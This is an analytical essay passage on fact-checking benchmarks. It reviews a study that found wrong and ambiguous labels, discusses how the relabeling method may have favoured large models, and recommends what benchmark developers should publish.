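*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for unclear statements and wrong labels in 14 benchmarks for checkers. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement.

A language model first read each statement without its document and discarded any that seemed unverifiable or ambiguous, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42% of the examples. Of 100 statements sampled at random from each benchmark, between 15 and 94 passed.

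The filter used by Seo and colleagues rejected 38 of 100 claims from the dataset by Wang and colleagues, whose annotators had considered nearly all of the dataset's claims worth checking. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because Seo and colleagues wanted a clean set and didn't mind losing usable statements. Still, annotators who can see the full answer may not notice that a claim lacks context.

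Filtering and balancing the labels left 1,749 examples. Four models judged them, and three automatic reviewers examined a model's reasoning whenever it disagreed with the original label. In 344 cases the reasoning passed all three reviews, and two of the paper's authors then read each case. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 examples), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 68 cases in which the model was wrong. The corrected and unambiguous examples became a new benchmark, CLEARFACTS, and the ambiguous ones went into a separate set, GRAYFACTS.

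The largest group of ambiguous examples, 38%, involved missing or indirect context. In one typical case, the statement gives a person's full name but the document gives only part of it. An extractor can cause this mismatch by completing a name, which makes the statement clearer on its own but harder to match with its evidence. Another 30% had vague wording or more than one reading, and 20% required knowledge that the document didn't contain.

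Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine:

| Checker | F1 with original labels | Rank | F1 on CLEARFACTS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

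Seo and colleagues' search for faulty labels probably favoured the large general models. They examined only examples where at least one of four such models disagreed with the original label, so every correction moved a label towards a model's verdict. If all four models shared a mistake with the original annotators, nobody examined it. The co-authors who reviewed the examples also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which may have influenced them. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to reduce this bias, but o1 and similar models are likely to make many of the same judgements as those four.

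The same selection effect seems to explain the scores on GRAYFACTS. An example could enter the set only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to do badly. OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4, far below the roughly 50 that random guessing would give on evenly balanced labels, while MiniCheck scored 30.9. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently, but the selection effect is a simpler explanation.

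The correction may still be right overall. Seo and colleagues rejected the models' reasoning in 68 cases, so they didn't simply defer to the models, and preliminary tests suggested that few faulty labels remained among the examples they hadn't read. Reading a random sample of those examples would be a stronger check. They also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many statements. The share of unclear examples in the unfiltered data could well be higher.

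### What a benchmark should publish

The most useful thing to publish is the list of claims, with each claim shown before and after rewriting and linked to its source sentence. Other researchers could then remove opinions, merge overlapping claims or try another checker without repeating the extraction. Publishing only the prompt and model name is not enough to reproduce the claims, because the model may be withdrawn. Chiang and Lee point out that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3.5 model that they and Min and colleagues had used to extract claims, so neither set of results can be reproduced exactly. This made little difference in their case, since extraction with ChatGPT gave almost the same scores.

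Researchers should also publish:

- the extractor's full prompt, including the worked examples, and the exact version of the model;
- the number of supported, contradicted and undecided claims in each answer, and how many statements the extractor dropped and why;
- whether refusals count, and how they affect the average;
- the value of K, fixed before new models join the comparison;
- the evidence and context that the checker sees with each claim.

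With these counts, a reader could recalculate precision with or without undecided claims, or F1 for any value of K. Details of the checker are just as important. For *MedScore*, Huang and colleagues compared several extractors on medical answers, using the same verification methods for each so that they could separate the effect of the extractor from the effect of the search. They found that the choice of verification method greatly changed the score.

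A ranking should come with results from at least one other extractor that follows a different rule for selecting statements. If two models change places, benchmark developers should report them as tied or explain which rule they prefer. Confidence intervals don't replace this comparison, because they show how much a score might vary with different prompts, not with a different extractor.

Benchmarks with fixed verdicts should release each annotator's label and keep ambiguous claims in a separate group instead of deleting them. Researchers could then score a checker on the clear claims and separately measure how often it marks ambiguous claims as unresolvable.
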